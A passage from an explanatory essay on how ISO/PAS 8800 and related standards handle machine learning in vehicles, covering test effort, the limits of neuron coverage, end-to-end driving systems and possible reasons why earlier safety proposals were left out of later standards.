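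The amount of work is one reason to treat passes and failures differently. Hawkins's example has about 52,000 images of road signs, a fifth of which the developers set aside for internal testing. If a model classifies 95 per cent of those 10,400 images correctly, there are 9,880 passes and 520 failures. Checking the reasons for the passes would take a person about 165 hours at one minute each, and the developers in the example train many candidate models.

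But in the same example, passes also deserve some attention, because the images come from German roads and the detector is for British ones. If German signs tend to stand against a particular background, a model could learn to rely on that background and still do well on the internal test images, which are also German. Developers who looked only at failures would miss this. As a compromise, they could examine a random sample of passes for the one model they select.

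### Tables of methods and neuron coverage

In 2017, Salay and colleagues proposed rewriting the tables in Part 6 of ISO 26262 in terms of intent, but ISO has not done so. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 contained about six pages on tailoring Part 6 for machine learning, but only in an informative annex.

The requirement about unintended functionality is closer to the early proposals. It states one purpose of code coverage and lets developers find a method that suits their model.

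In its overview *ISO/PAS 8800*, Validas, a company that helps manufacturers qualify software tools, criticizes the requirement to justify the chosen AI as less concrete than traditional rules that recommend equivalence classes or code coverage. The contrast is partly mistaken because the ISO/PAS 8800 specification still relies on traditional methods for deriving test cases, including equivalence classes, so code coverage is the better example. Validas also notes that the specification lacks AI-specific verification methods and metrics like those in VDE-AR 2842-61, a German application rule.

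According to O'Brien, companies benefit from being free to develop their own techniques, but the industry has not yet agreed on how they should demonstrate that they have reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level. A small supplier may benefit little from this freedom if it cannot predict which method its assessor will accept.

ISO could have replaced code coverage with neuron coverage, which Salay and Czarnecki accepted as serving a similar purpose. Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in *DeepXplore* (2017) and showed that it distinguishes between sets of tests better than code coverage does. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed all the code of every network tested but never activated more than 34 per cent of the neurons. This shows that neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage, but it doesn't show that achieving it helps to find faults.

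Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing algorithms that alter images to make a network fail and added a term that rewards activating a wider range of neurons. The resulting test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes.

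The experiment used artificially altered images, so coverage may still be a useful measure of how varied a set of real photographs is. The data requirements that Salay and Czarnecki applied to additional test cases would also exclude many unnatural images. But the experiment is evidence against setting a minimum coverage figure, because a team could reach it by generating worse tests, so it was sensible to leave such a figure out of a standard. ISO/PAS 8800 may mention neuron coverage, but this is unconfirmed because its section on methods for testing AI components is not free to read.

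### End-to-end driving

Carmakers have since sold systems that use end-to-end learning, despite the 2017 advice that ISO 26262 should not encourage it. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which reached customers in early 2024, describe a single end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. The driver still has to supervise the system.

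In October 2025 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas with this software after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. These reports do not show that end-to-end learning is more dangerous than a modular design, because they include no comparison with other systems and no figure for distance driven, and some of the cars may have had older software.

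Intermediate outputs would help engineers find the causes of such errors. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus because its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear half, even though the rear had been detected. Because detection and tracking were separate components, engineers could tell that the tracking had failed and the detection had worked, although the separation did not prevent the crash.

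Other companies have combined learned driving with outputs that engineers can check. Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it trains the parts of its driving model together, but that the model still produces descriptions of objects and the road, which help validate the planned path. In January 2026 NVIDIA described the driver assistance system in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA as two parallel sets of software. An end-to-end AI does most of the driving, and a conventional system provides redundancy and safety limits, much like the safety envelope that Salay and colleagues recommended.

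#### What the standards require of such systems

ISO/PAS 8800 is broad enough to include networks that the 2017 advice would have discouraged, but including them is not an endorsement. The requirements that Hawkins restates still assume some division into components. Developers must allocate safety requirements to AI components, test the components that can run on their own, and integrate them step by step into a complete AI system. A system made of one network has only one component, so there is almost nothing to allocate or integrate.

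Annex F, on software units in neural networks, might help if it addresses how unstable these units are when the network is retrained. The draft gave the subject about three pages.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a related assumption in ISO/PAS 8800, that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that engineers have not done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

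For an end-to-end network, the translation is harder still, because there is no separate detector that engineers could assign a miss rate to. They may have to test the driving as a whole, which takes much more effort. At 95 per cent confidence, showing that a detector misses at most 5 per cent of signs takes 59 independent encounters without a miss, while verifying a limit of one incident in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving.

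*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models used in vehicles. The problems include latency, the time a model takes to respond, and value alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues what people want. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and one of the methods it suggests, reward modelling, can require expensive further training with feedback from people or other AI models. The paper distinguishes "upstream" assurance, which involves the company that provides the model, from "downstream" assurance in the vehicle. A carmaker that buys a finished model may be able to add safeguards around it but not change how the provider trained it.

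ISO/PAS 8800's broad scope is still preferable to excluding end-to-end systems, because manufacturers of those systems would have had less guidance on data, monitoring and safety arguments if it had covered only learned components in a conventional architecture. But no known requirement obliges these manufacturers to provide intermediate outputs or an independent check, although Waymo and NVIDIA have shown that both are compatible with learned driving.

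### Documented reasons and likely ones

ISO says it avoids detailed requirements because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly. It also says that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. These reasons explain why the document would not prescribe neuron coverage or a particular way to analyse features.

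They do not explain the apparent absence of MLIN1 ("Use a program if a program will do"), which is short, applies to every kind of AI and would not go out of date. ISO has published no reasons for rejecting this or any of the other five proposals, and there is no public evidence that the committee discussed them. "Dropped" may therefore be the wrong word, since it suggests that somebody considered them.

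Later standards plausibly weakened or left out these proposals because safety engineers now examine different things. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from the implementation to data and tools. Most of the six proposals concern the implementation: whether to use a program, which model to choose, what features it uses and how to check its internal structure. The same researchers' requirements for data sets fared much better in later standards. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, praise the document for not simply patching a conventional approach to accommodate AI. If the committee also wanted to do more than patch, revising old tables would have been a low priority.

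Companies may also have come to accept opaque models. For *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and industry professionals. One theme in the answers was that black boxes are inevitable and that industry and society will have to accept them. A rule in favour of interpretable models would have little effect if every team gave the same justification for an exception. But the thesis appeared after ISO/PAS 8800, and twelve interviews cannot establish what the committee thought.

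The interviews also suggest that making a technique optional may have the same effect as leaving it out. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld found that some individuals knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations mostly had no formal process for conforming to it. A company that has not yet organised its work around the mandatory clauses is unlikely to start with a technique described in two pages of an informative annex.
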